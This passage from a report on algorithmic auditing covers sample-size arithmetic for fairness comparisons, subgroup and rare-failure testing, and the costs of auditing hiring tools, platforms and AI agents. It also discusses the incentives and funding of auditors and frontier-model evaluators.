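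Upturn also describes one person who did lose eligibility. This person had had a stroke and had heart failure, severe pain and incontinence, but scored 9 points. The same answers would have qualified them for care in Nebraska and Mississippi. As with the nurse, one shocking case doesn't show how common such cases are.

### The sample size for comparing two rates

The Missouri audit estimated a single rate. Comparing the rates of two groups takes more cases, because chance affects both. Suppose a system rejects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, and the auditor tests n cases from each. If the auditor repeated the audit with fresh cases, the observed difference would vary around the true one, typically by the standard error, √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

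The auditor now makes two choices. The first is the significance level, the risk of reporting a difference when none exists. At the usual 5 per cent, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The second is the power. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. For 80 per cent power, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero. It must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

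n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rejection rates of 20 and 15 per cent, the first term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 900 cases in each group. For rates of 20 and 18 per cent, the bracket hardly changes but the squared difference falls to 0.0004, and the auditor needs about 6,000 cases in each group. As a rule of thumb, halving the difference quadruples the number of cases.

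*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general version of this formula, which allows for groups of different sizes and for a tolerance, a gap that the auditor is willing to accept. For example, to show that a five-point gap exceeds a tolerance of two points, the auditor needs about 2,500 cases per group instead of 900. The most efficient split between the groups depends on how much the outcome varies within each one, and it is nearly equal for rates as close as 20 and 15 per cent. An equal split is hard to get when one group is small. If 5 per cent of applicants belong to a minority, a random sample must contain 18,000 applicants to include 900 from that minority.

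Comparing error rates takes even more cases. An auditor might want to compare how often the hospital group's filter rejects qualified women and qualified men. If only 30 per cent of applicants are qualified, finding 900 qualified people in each group means judging 3,000 applications per group. In an example with a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases to compare true positive rates (the share of real positives that the model identifies) as to compare the shares of positive predictions.

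Labelling errors also increase the number of cases needed. If labellers get one case in ten wrong, in both directions, true rates of 20 and 15 per cent will look like 26 and 22. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the auditor needs about 1,800 cases per group to detect it.

Pairing reduces the number of CVs an auditor needs. In the earlier test of the filter with 500 pairs of CVs, the two versions got different decisions in 8 per cent of pairs, and the net difference was four percentage points. To detect a difference like that with 80 per cent power, an auditor needs about 390 pairs, or 780 CVs. With separate CVs for women and men, and rejection rates of 20 and 16 per cent, the auditor would need nearly 2,900. Paired CVs are identical except for the name, so differences in experience or training don't add noise.

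### Subgroups and repeated tests

A system can treat women and men alike on average, and Black and white people alike, and still treat Black women badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In it, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts only the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so an auditor who checks one attribute at a time will find nothing wrong.

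The number of cases needed grows quickly when an auditor checks combinations of attributes. Five attributes with four values each, such as four age bands and four levels of education, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 900 cases each, the auditor needs more than 920,000 cases, and that assumes every combination is equally common, when in a real population some will contain almost nobody. Including groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as all women over 60, brings the total to 3,124 groups.

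More comparisons also mean more false alarms. An auditor who makes 100 comparisons at the 5 per cent level should expect about five significant results even if the system treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 100 must reach the 0.05 per cent level. The observed difference then has to be 3.48 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which raises the 900 cases needed per group to about 2,150.

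| True rates in the two groups | Cases per group, one comparison | Cases per group, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 350 | 840 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 2,150 |
| 20% and 18% | 6,000 | 14,400 |
| 20% and 19% | 24,600 | 58,600 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | 235,000 | 560,000 |

The correction is strict, but auditors can use milder ones that limit the share of false alarms among the reported findings. An auditor who commits in advance to a single comparison needs no correction. Auditors therefore have a statistical reason, as well as practical ones, to concentrate on one suspected problem.

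### When a group is too small to test

A group can be too small for an auditor to show that a system refuses its members unusually often, even if it refused every one. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the minimum size for different refusal rates. If a system refuses half of all people, an auditor needs at least nine refusals in a group of ten to call the difference statistically significant. If it refuses 90 per cent, the group needs at least 35 members, even if the system refused them all. At that rate, everyone in a group of ten would be refused by chance about 35 per cent of the time. The probability drops to 2.5 per cent, the usual cutoff in each direction, only when the group has about 35 people.

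Many selective systems, such as those for popular jobs, refuse most applicants, so the limit matters in practice. Ferrara and colleagues also tested standard datasets from fairness research and found that dividing people by just two attributes at once can leave groups so small that common methods flag discrimination on evidence too weak to support it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that rules with a fixed threshold both flag chance gaps and miss real ones. For example, a rule that flags only gaps above 20 points will often flag chance results in a group of ten, and will miss a real two-point gap between groups of 10,000.

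Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured the problem on a clinical benchmark. They generated 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict who had the disease, and divided the test patients by 15 attributes, such as race, age and insurance, and by three combinations of attributes. The median subgroup had 308 patients. Of the 78 subgroups, 54 had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Only patients who have the disease count towards the true positive rate, and the smallest racial group had about nine of them.

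For each attribute, Roy and colleagues compared the largest gap in error rates with the smallest gap they could expect to detect. The largest gap between age groups was 11 percentage points, but they could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The age gap was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, and they rightly do not conclude that the models treated all ages alike. By the same standard, 12 of the 15 attributes had too few patients to reliably detect the gap observed. That standard seems too strict, though, since seven of those 12 gaps were significant for all 16 diseases. It is based on only the smallest subgroup, while the significance test used all the subgroups.

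Their paper also estimates that detecting a five-point gap with 80 per cent power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. This figure is unreliable because the same power table lists a gap of 4.6 points as detectable with only 1,000 per group, and smaller gaps take more patients to detect. Since the patients are artificial, the benchmark can't show how common such gaps are in real hospitals, but it does show how quickly groups become too small to test when an auditor divides a sizeable dataset.

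### Rare failures

Suppose the hospital group's filter makes the mistake it made with the nurse once in every 10,000 applications. The probability that n random queries all miss it is 0.9999 to the power of n, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000, so an auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the same estimate. An auditor who sends 30,000 random queries and sees no failure can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

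Measuring the failure rate takes far more queries. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs roughly a million queries to see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within a fifth. Showing that the mistake happens to women twice as often as to men, at 2 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000, takes about 235,000 queries for each sex. Somebody also has to recognise the failures among the outputs. A labeller who wrongly flags 1 per cent of the correct decisions would produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000 queries, alongside perhaps three real failures.

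Ordinary users find rare failures without trying to. If many employers shared the filter and it processed 10 million applications, it would make the mistake about 1,000 times. If one in fifty of the affected applicants noticed and posted a screenshot, the public would see 20 screenshots, more than enough to establish that the failure happens. But 20 screenshots would also appear if the filter made the mistake only once in 100,000 applications and one in five affected applicants posted. Nobody can reliably estimate the failure rate from the screenshots without knowing what share of affected applicants noticed and posted.

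### Choosing queries instead of drawing them at random

An auditor who correctly suspects which applicants are affected needs far fewer queries. Suppose the mistake happens only to applicants with both a foreign diploma and a career break, who are 1 per cent of the total, and the filter makes it with 1 per cent of them. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but an auditor who sends only CVs of this kind needs about 300 queries, instead of 30,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. The 1 per cent failure rate on these CVs greatly overstates the overall rate, so the auditor must also find out how common such applicants are and check that the filter doesn't make the mistake with others.

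Auditors can also use each answer to choose the next query, which the probes in the experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho did not allow. Suppose the filter rejects everyone below some minimum number of years of experience, between 0 and 40. The auditor starts with a CV that shows 20 years. If the filter accepts it, the auditor tries 10, and continues halving the range with each query. Ten queries locate the minimum to within about two weeks. An auditor who knows how experience is distributed among female and male applicants can calculate the gap between their rejection rates without sending any more CVs.

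*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) analyzes this idea mathematically. With random queries, the number needed to estimate the gap to within an error ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². With adaptive queries, the number grows with d × log(1/ε) for some simple models, which add up d weighted attributes and compare the total with a cutoff. For an error of one percentage point and ten attributes, the first expression is 10,000 and the second about 46. These aren't actual query counts, because both expressions leave out constant factors, but the second grows much more slowly as the auditor demands more precision.

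In the best strategy without randomness, the auditor lists every model the company might be using and strikes out those that contradict an answer. The auditor always picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries if the answer is the least helpful one possible, and stops when all the remaining models imply nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang prove that no other strategy without randomness can guarantee the result with fewer queries. Finding the best next query is computationally intractable, so they also propose a randomised method that is easier to compute and needs only somewhat more queries.

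These savings are possible only if the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and how the relevant traits are distributed in the population. An outsider testing a commercial hiring filter usually knows neither. Random sampling works without knowing the type of model, which is a good reason to keep using it.

Adaptive querying can also protect against a company that changes its model after the audit. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor tests a random half of the possible cases in a group and estimates the gap accurately. The company then keeps the model's outputs for those cases and changes the others, which can shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points. A well-chosen set of queries can rule this out, because every model that produces the same outputs for them must have nearly the same gap. This guarantee can take more queries than estimating the gap accurately once.

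### The difficulty of searching every subgroup

A computer can check each of 1,024 combinations, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Fifty attributes with two values each give more than a thousand trillion. Kearns and colleagues show that the number of cases needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the amount of data is not the main obstacle. This is consistent with the calculation of 920,000 cases for 1,024 subgroups, because the two use different measures. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of applicants and is rejected every time, while the filter rejects 40 per cent of everyone else, it scores only 0.0006. Ferrara and colleagues object, with good reason, that such a measure may fail to protect small groups even when a system treats them very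 badly.

The main obstacle is computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the machine learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts a set of labels better than guessing, even though no rule fits them perfectly. For example, if the filter mistreats women over 60, then the rule "female and over 60" helps to predict its rejections. Researchers already knew that this learning problem is hard in the worst case, even for rules that just join a few conditions with "and". So auditors should not expect a fast method that always detects a mistreated subgroup when there is one.

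*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) strengthens this result. Even deciding whether a mistreated subgroup exists, without naming it, is hard.

Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary methods such as logistic regression often solve learning problems that are hard in the worst case, and that an auditor can use these methods to search for mistreated subgroups. They did so on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, and found that standard machine learning can produce models that are unfair to such subgroups. An auditor who finds a subgroup can confirm the mistreatment by counting cases, preferably in fresh data. If the search finds nothing, a mistreated subgroup may still exist. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* offers a remedy for data that pass certain statistical tests. If a search of such data finds no group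 that suffers significant harm, the auditor can guarantee that the classifier is fair by the chosen measure.

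## Money, time and skill: what audits have cost

Few external auditors publish what they spent. Those who do usually report what they paid others but leave out their own working hours, which probably cost more.

### Four budgets

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) is one of the more detailed accounts of the resources used in an audit. The researchers tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two hiring tools that predict an applicant's personality from a CV or LinkedIn profile, to see whether the scores stayed the same when nothing relevant to the job had changed. They paid $2,250 for nine months of Humantic AI and $753.82 for Crystal, and ran the tests from 23 November 2020 to 16 September 2021. They recruited 94 graduate students, who supplied CVs and profiles in return for seeing their own personality scores.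 Eight people wrote the paper, with support from three US government research grants and one from their university.

Some of those ten months were unavoidable. To test whether a person's score is stable over time, the auditors had to score LinkedIn profiles, wait seven months or more, and score them again. They were also delayed when they discovered that if a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI imported the LinkedIn profile and reused it whenever that email address appeared again. They had to strip the identifying details from the CVs and score them again, about four months after the first round. Because of that gap, they could not fully separate the effect of adding a LinkedIn link from any change in the tool.

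For a tool that helps decide who gets a job, the auditors required a correlation of at least 0.90 between sets of scores that should match. Crystal's "dominance" scores for the same CVs in PDF and plain text correlated at only 0.82, and two people's "steadiness" scores were roughly twice as high when the CV was a PDF. Anyone with a subscription and the right CV could have found one such jump, but showing that the scores were unreliable in general required a group of participants.

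One week into the tests, Humantic AI's staff worked out that their new customer was auditing them, and offered to collaborate. The auditors refused because they wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, although collaboration might have given them access to the model's data and design. They had no reason to think the company then changed its tool, but they could not rule it out.

In advertising experiments, the auditor pays for every observation. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran pairs of advertisements for similar jobs at companies with different workforces. For example, 98 per cent of delivery drivers at Domino's were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Since the two jobs require similar qualifications, a platform that shows the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men than the Instacart one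 is reproducing the existing imbalance. Facebook did this in all three job categories tested. On LinkedIn, the only significant difference was borderline and, according to the researchers, ran in the opposite direction.

The advertisements cost close to $5,000, and the researchers also spent several months on design and data collection. They put the cost of an earlier study of political advertising, *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), at up to $13,000. Facebook charges advertisers each time it shows an advertisement or, with some settings, for each click. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many views or clicks, so it roughly quadruples the bill.

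Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, paid much less because they began with a small test. To find out whether Apple News personalises its "Trending Stories", they hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to take screenshots at the same moment. The task took about six minutes, worth roughly $0.75 at the US minimum wage, but they paid each person $4.00 so that people would wait for the agreed time. The 89 screenshots would have cost about $356 at that rate, before any commission. The screenshots showed no sign of personalisation, so the researchers could collect everything else from a simulated iPhone. They had to write the software to control it, but it gathered 4,412 stories in 62 days without any more paid participants.

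*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figure for labour. Repeating earlier audits took roughly nine person-months of work over five months. If a person-month costs $5,000 in pay and overheads, the labour cost $45,000, or 15 times the hiring audit's subscription costs.

| Audit | Fees to the auditee | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
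| Rhea and colleagues | $3,004 in subscriptions | 94 students, unpaid | About ten months of testing |
| Imana and colleagues | Close to $5,000 in advertisements | None recruited | Several months of preparation |
| Bandy and Diakopoulos | None | About $356 for 89 screenshots | 62 days of automated collection |
| Mosnar and colleagues | None | None recruited | About nine person-months |

Computing was probably a minor item in all four, since the tests ran on browsers, simulators and short programs.

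### The price of testing AI agents

Computing is a major expense in audits of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Every step costs money. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Each run was one attempt at one task and cost about $1.84 on average.

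Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on one programming benchmark. Running a typical agent once on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs about $800, but the most expensive agent cost $2,829 on a single benchmark. Spending more doesn't reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. Auditors can't pick the cheaper agent as a user could, because they have to test whichever system people are using.

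PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Evaluating one agent once costs about $9,500. About $8,000 of this ($400 per paper) pays for the agent's use of its model, and $1,320 ($66 per paper) pays for a second model to grade the work. Most of the rest is spent on renting processors.

These costs cover only running existing tests. PaperBench's grading scheme, for example, has 8,316 criteria, which somebody had to write before the first run. An auditor working on the same scale must also design the tasks, decide what counts as a failure and check the grading, so the cost of running a benchmark is a lower bound on the cost of such an audit.

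Many audits can be smaller, though, because they cover one system instead of nine models. Suppose the imaginary hospital group replaced its filter with an agent, and the auditor had to pay the leaderboard's average price for each CV. The test with 500 pairs of CVs would then cost about $1,840. But if the agent made a rare mistake on the CVs of 2 in 10,000 women and 1 in 10,000 men, showing the difference would cost about $865,000.

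Auditors can pay less by waiting. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, found that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but estimated that thorough and timely tests of the newest capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. By the time a capability is cheap to test, it is also cheap to use, so its faults may already affect many more people.

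### Why agents need repeated tests

An agent can complete a task once and fail at it on the next attempt. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which success fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed on all eight of eight runs. If the agent had had a 60 per cent chance of success on each run of every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. So it could do some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, and a single run can't show which are which.

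Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to over $75,000. By April 2026, the leaderboard's organisers had paused testing new models to work on reliability.

To estimate how often a system fails across all its users, it is usually better to spend the money on new cases than on repeating old ones. Repetition matters more when the auditor wants to attribute a particular failure to a particular cause. If the hospital group's agent were erratic, it would sometimes accept one of two identical CVs and reject the other. Over 500 pairs, these inconsistencies would affect women and men about equally and largely cancel out, although they would make a real difference harder to detect. A single pair would be evidence of bias only if the auditor had sent both CVs many times.

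Auditors of older kinds of systems have the same problem. Mosnar and colleagues ran two TikTok accounts that behaved identically, yet the hashtags on the videos the accounts received were on average only 10 per cent similar. Without this comparison, they might have attributed ordinary variation to the factor they were testing, such as liking a video.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers have found ways to run static benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions, with far less computing. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing for one large collection of such tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Others reduced an exam of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2 per cent. Many questions on a long list are redundant, and a small share often accounts for most of the difference between models.

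Agent benchmarks start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task requires a long run. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory, so a short test that works with one scaffold may give misleading results with another.

Ndzomga shortens agent tests by keeping only tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents completed. If a share p of agents complete a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed and 0.09 when nine in ten do. The method removes 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, which makes the tests roughly 2 to 3.5 times shorter.

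This saving is much less useful to an auditor than to the organiser of a leaderboard. The short tests ranked agents well, with correlations of 0.90 or more with the full ranking, but they predicted the actual scores less reliably. They explained 90 per cent of the variation in full scores in the easiest comparison, but only 65 per cent when the agents used a scaffold that was missing from the earlier data. An auditor usually wants to know how often one system fails, which its rank doesn't show. The method also drops the tasks that nearly every agent completes, so it would miss a system that fails at something easy.

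Newer work may allow larger savings. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and calculated how reliably each one ranks the underlying models. For a benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds, their formula is:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + R/(n × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T reflects how far some tasks suit particular models, S reflects how far some scaffolds do, and R is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and R/(n × s) but not S/s. If S were as large as M and the benchmark used two scaffolds, the reliability could never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. On the real benchmarks, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10.

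This limit mostly doesn't apply to audits of a finished product, because the product comes with one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone. An auditor can therefore say a lot about the product but should be cautious about blaming its model, which may behave differently in another company's product.

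They also project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Choosing tests this way could cut costs by up to 83 per cent. That is more than the earlier savings, but it is a projection and again applies to rankings. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping each run early and predicting how it would have ended. This could help an auditor estimate a failure rate for less money, though a company could reasonably dispute a failure that the auditor had only predicted.

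### Skills and tools

A single audit can require a combination of skills that few people have. The team that tested the hiring tools included computer and data scientists, a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and an investigative journalist, and its members describe working together as necessary and challenging. Auditors often need to know the field to judge what counts as a failure. The 0.90 threshold, for instance, comes from the standards for psychological tests, and a programmer who didn't know them might have considered a correlation of 0.82 quite good.

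The law can also affect how an audit is designed. US employers may prefer qualified applicants, so a platform could defend showing a job ad to more men than women by saying that more of the qualified people were men. To rule out this defence, Imana and colleagues chose pairs of jobs with similar requirements.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools to audit them, and catalogued 390 tools. More than 180 help to set or manage standards, and over 100 help to measure a system's performance. About 45 help auditors to discover harms, and only two help them to communicate their results. The researchers found none designed for cleaning and managing an audit's data, though this can take most of an audit's time. One government auditor said that "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and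 columns in a dataset meant and how to combine them.

Auditors often build their own tools. One journalist said in an interview that scrapers almost always have to be custom-built and take a huge amount of work to keep running. The journalist also complained about the legal work needed to launch even one tool. Several interviewees feared retaliation by the platform, or prosecution under US anti-hacking law for breaking its terms of use. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were collecting data on its advertising through volunteers' browsers.

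The interviewees wanted money for maintenance as well as for new tools, because the auditors who make a tool usually have to keep it working themselves. The interviewees came from North America and Europe, and the researchers found them mainly through their own contacts, so auditors with fewer resources may face worse shortages. The catalogue ends in September 2023. AI can now do some of the tedious work, as it did in the investigation of OpenAI's agents, though people must still check it.

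### Paying for the same audit again

An audit's findings apply to the system as it was during the test. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated parts of two TikTok audits, one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and colleagues, more than three and a half years after the first. Boeker and Urman had found that following an account influenced TikTok's recommendations more than any other factor they tested. In the new audit, the time spent watching a video had the most influence. Different users' feeds also had much less in common than before.

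It is hard to tell how much of this came from changes in TikTok's algorithm. The videos had also changed, and the new team used different topics and corrected what they saw as flaws in the earlier methods. They also found that the choice of metric could completely change the result. When they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok does not properly record these actions when users take them on its website. Following an account may therefore matter more than the new results suggest.

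The researchers spent much of the nine person-months on problems that the earlier auditors or TikTok had created. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the other's link to its code was broken. TikTok had changed the structure of its pages and did so again several times during the new audit. It banned five of the artificial accounts before the tests ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. An auditor who wants to check a platform every year will probably have to repeat some of this work each time.

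Sharing test results more fully could remove part of the cost. Hugging Face describes how an AI company may pay for a set of agent tests, and then academics, an audit organisation and a journalist may each pay to run much the same tests again. They repeat the tests because testers usually publish a single score and don't release the record of each run. Hugging Face argues that using the results of expensive tests twice would save more than every method of shortening them. It gives no calculation for this, and it has an interest in the idea because it hosts a collection of shared results. Full records would also have helped Mosnar and colleagues, who could not work out whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only the videos on offer, because they did not have the videos that the earlier accounts had received.

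## Who pays for audits and what they gain

Whoever pays for an audit seldom gets most of the benefit. If an auditor shows that a hiring filter treats women unfairly and the company corrects it, every later applicant gains, but none of them pays the auditor. The auditor gets only a private reward, such as a publication, a news story, a fee or new donations. In the simplest model of the decision, an audit is worthwhile for the auditor if

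chance of a finding × private reward > cost

Private rewards can favour small tests over systematic audits, as an example with invented numbers shows. A quick test for one conspicuous failure costs $500 and has a 0.3 chance of finding it, which would bring a reward of $10,000. The expected reward is $3,000, so the auditor gains $2,500 on average. A systematic audit costs $40,000 and has a 0.6 chance of a finding, which would bring a reward of $30,000. The expected reward is $18,000, so the auditor loses $22,000 on average. If the public would gain $500,000 from the finding, the systematic audit is worth $300,000 to the public on average, far more than it costs, but an auditor who considers only the private reward won't do it.

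The model leaves out grants, reputation and duty. A grant that covers part of the cost, whatever the audit finds, can close the gap, and in this example $22,000 would be just enough. A careful audit can build a reputation that leads to jobs and further grants, though a false accusation can ruin that reputation. Some auditors work at a loss because they think somebody should do the audits. These factors clearly matter, since researchers have published well over a hundred audits of online platforms, many of them large, and the model would predict far fewer.

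The model also assumes that an auditor who finds nothing earns nothing. This is roughly true of journalists, but a clean result can be worth more to a hired auditor than finding a problem.

### What each party pays and gains

An **auditee** that commissions an audit pays the fee and has to set aside staff time. If the audit finds a fault, the company can fix it before a journalist or regulator discovers it, but there is then evidence that the company knew. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, says companies' lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if an audit reveals a problem the company can't fix, and that this is the most common reason for not getting a job. A clean result has no such drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists confidence in developers' safety claims among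 the benefits of outside assessments. Companies therefore have most reason to commission audits they expect to pass. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) uses the term "audit-washing" for platforms' use of audits to legitimise what they already do.

A **hired auditor** spends staff time and earns the fee whatever the result, but future fees may depend on the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a client rehires the auditor with a probability of 0.8 after a clean report and 0.3 after a critical one, and that each new contract earns the auditor a $20,000 profit. A critical report then costs the auditor $10,000 in expected profit. If a false clean report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $200,000 for an honest report to be more profitable.

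Other industries provide evidence that this pressure makes auditors lenient. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and describes auditors chosen by the auditee as "lenient for re-selection". Raji and colleagues cite studies showing that car owners choose lenient inspectors when they can, and that emissions-testing stations lose customers when they fail cars. An auditor who hopes to sell the client other services has even more to lose. Arthur Andersen earned both auditing and consulting fees from Enron, the energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Some auditors do resist. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before publication.

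An **academic** contributes mostly working time, often with help from a grant, and gains a publication. A null result can also be publishable, as it was for the researchers who rarely found the echo chambers that critics had predicted. But it usually attracts less attention, which makes nine months of work a big risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models also risk losing access to them or facing legal threats.

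A **journalist** gets a story when an audit finds a problem but gains almost nothing when the system works, since few people want to read that a hospital's filter treated everybody alike. It therefore makes sense to run many small tests, drop those that show nothing and spend more only on the promising ones. This is efficient, but it means readers never learn how many systems passed.

A **campaign group** pays from donations, and a finding helps it win support, new donations or a court case. A clean result can weaken its campaign, so it has little reason to publish one. It may also face retaliation. Raji and colleagues report that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. But a group that represents the people at risk can have a strong reason to measure a broad pattern. The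 legal aid organisations that tested Missouri's home-care algorithm needed an estimate for the whole caseload. Because their clients could lose care, those clients received much of the benefit of a finding.

A **regulator** pays from public funds. A finding gives it grounds to act, and a reliable clean result lets it focus elsewhere, so its interests come closest to the public's. But a finding also creates work and may reveal that the regulator missed the problem earlier. Its main difficulty is capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Public testers can also overlook a problem for years. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems but didn't measure differences between demographic groups until outside auditors had exposed them. NIST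 then found that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

### Who funds the testing of frontier models

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models do most of the published testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models) to the organisation that ran it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The rest of their funding came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

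These figures depend on what developers and evaluators disclose, so the mapping may have missed some financial ties. Developers also write the system cards, and they have little reason to cite a hostile test by someone they didn't invite. The internal share therefore describes the evidence that developers present, and outsiders probably do more than 32 per cent of all testing.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors trusted the ratings, and many of the securities collapsed. AI developers can likewise choose their evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent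 evaluators in their companies, with employee-like access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish.

Evaluators can reduce the pressure by setting conditions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payments that depend on the result. Refusing such payments solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator paid a flat fee may still want the next contract.

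Philanthropy avoids that problem but is unpredictable and insufficient, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues. Some organisations combine several kinds of income. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, sells work to industry at prices meant to match those of consultants, and uses the profits mainly to subsidise its public research. On its *Support us* page, it promises to disclose industry sponsorship. It also says there that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, an interest that disclosure helps readers judge but does not remove.

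### Two hired audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics, two companies that sell software for screening job applicants, both invited auditors in and then publicised the results.

HireVue's software assesses candidates in video interviews, and its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. In 2019 AI researchers called the software's analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). HireVue hired ORCAA, an auditing firm, and in January 2021 it announced, quoting the auditors, that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

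ORCAA's audit covered only one use of HireVue's software, a test for candidates early in their careers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and experts on fairness, and identified concerns for the company to address. It did not examine the code or the training data. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The report also showed that HireVue had decided to phase out facial analysis before the audit, so the audit did not prompt that change.

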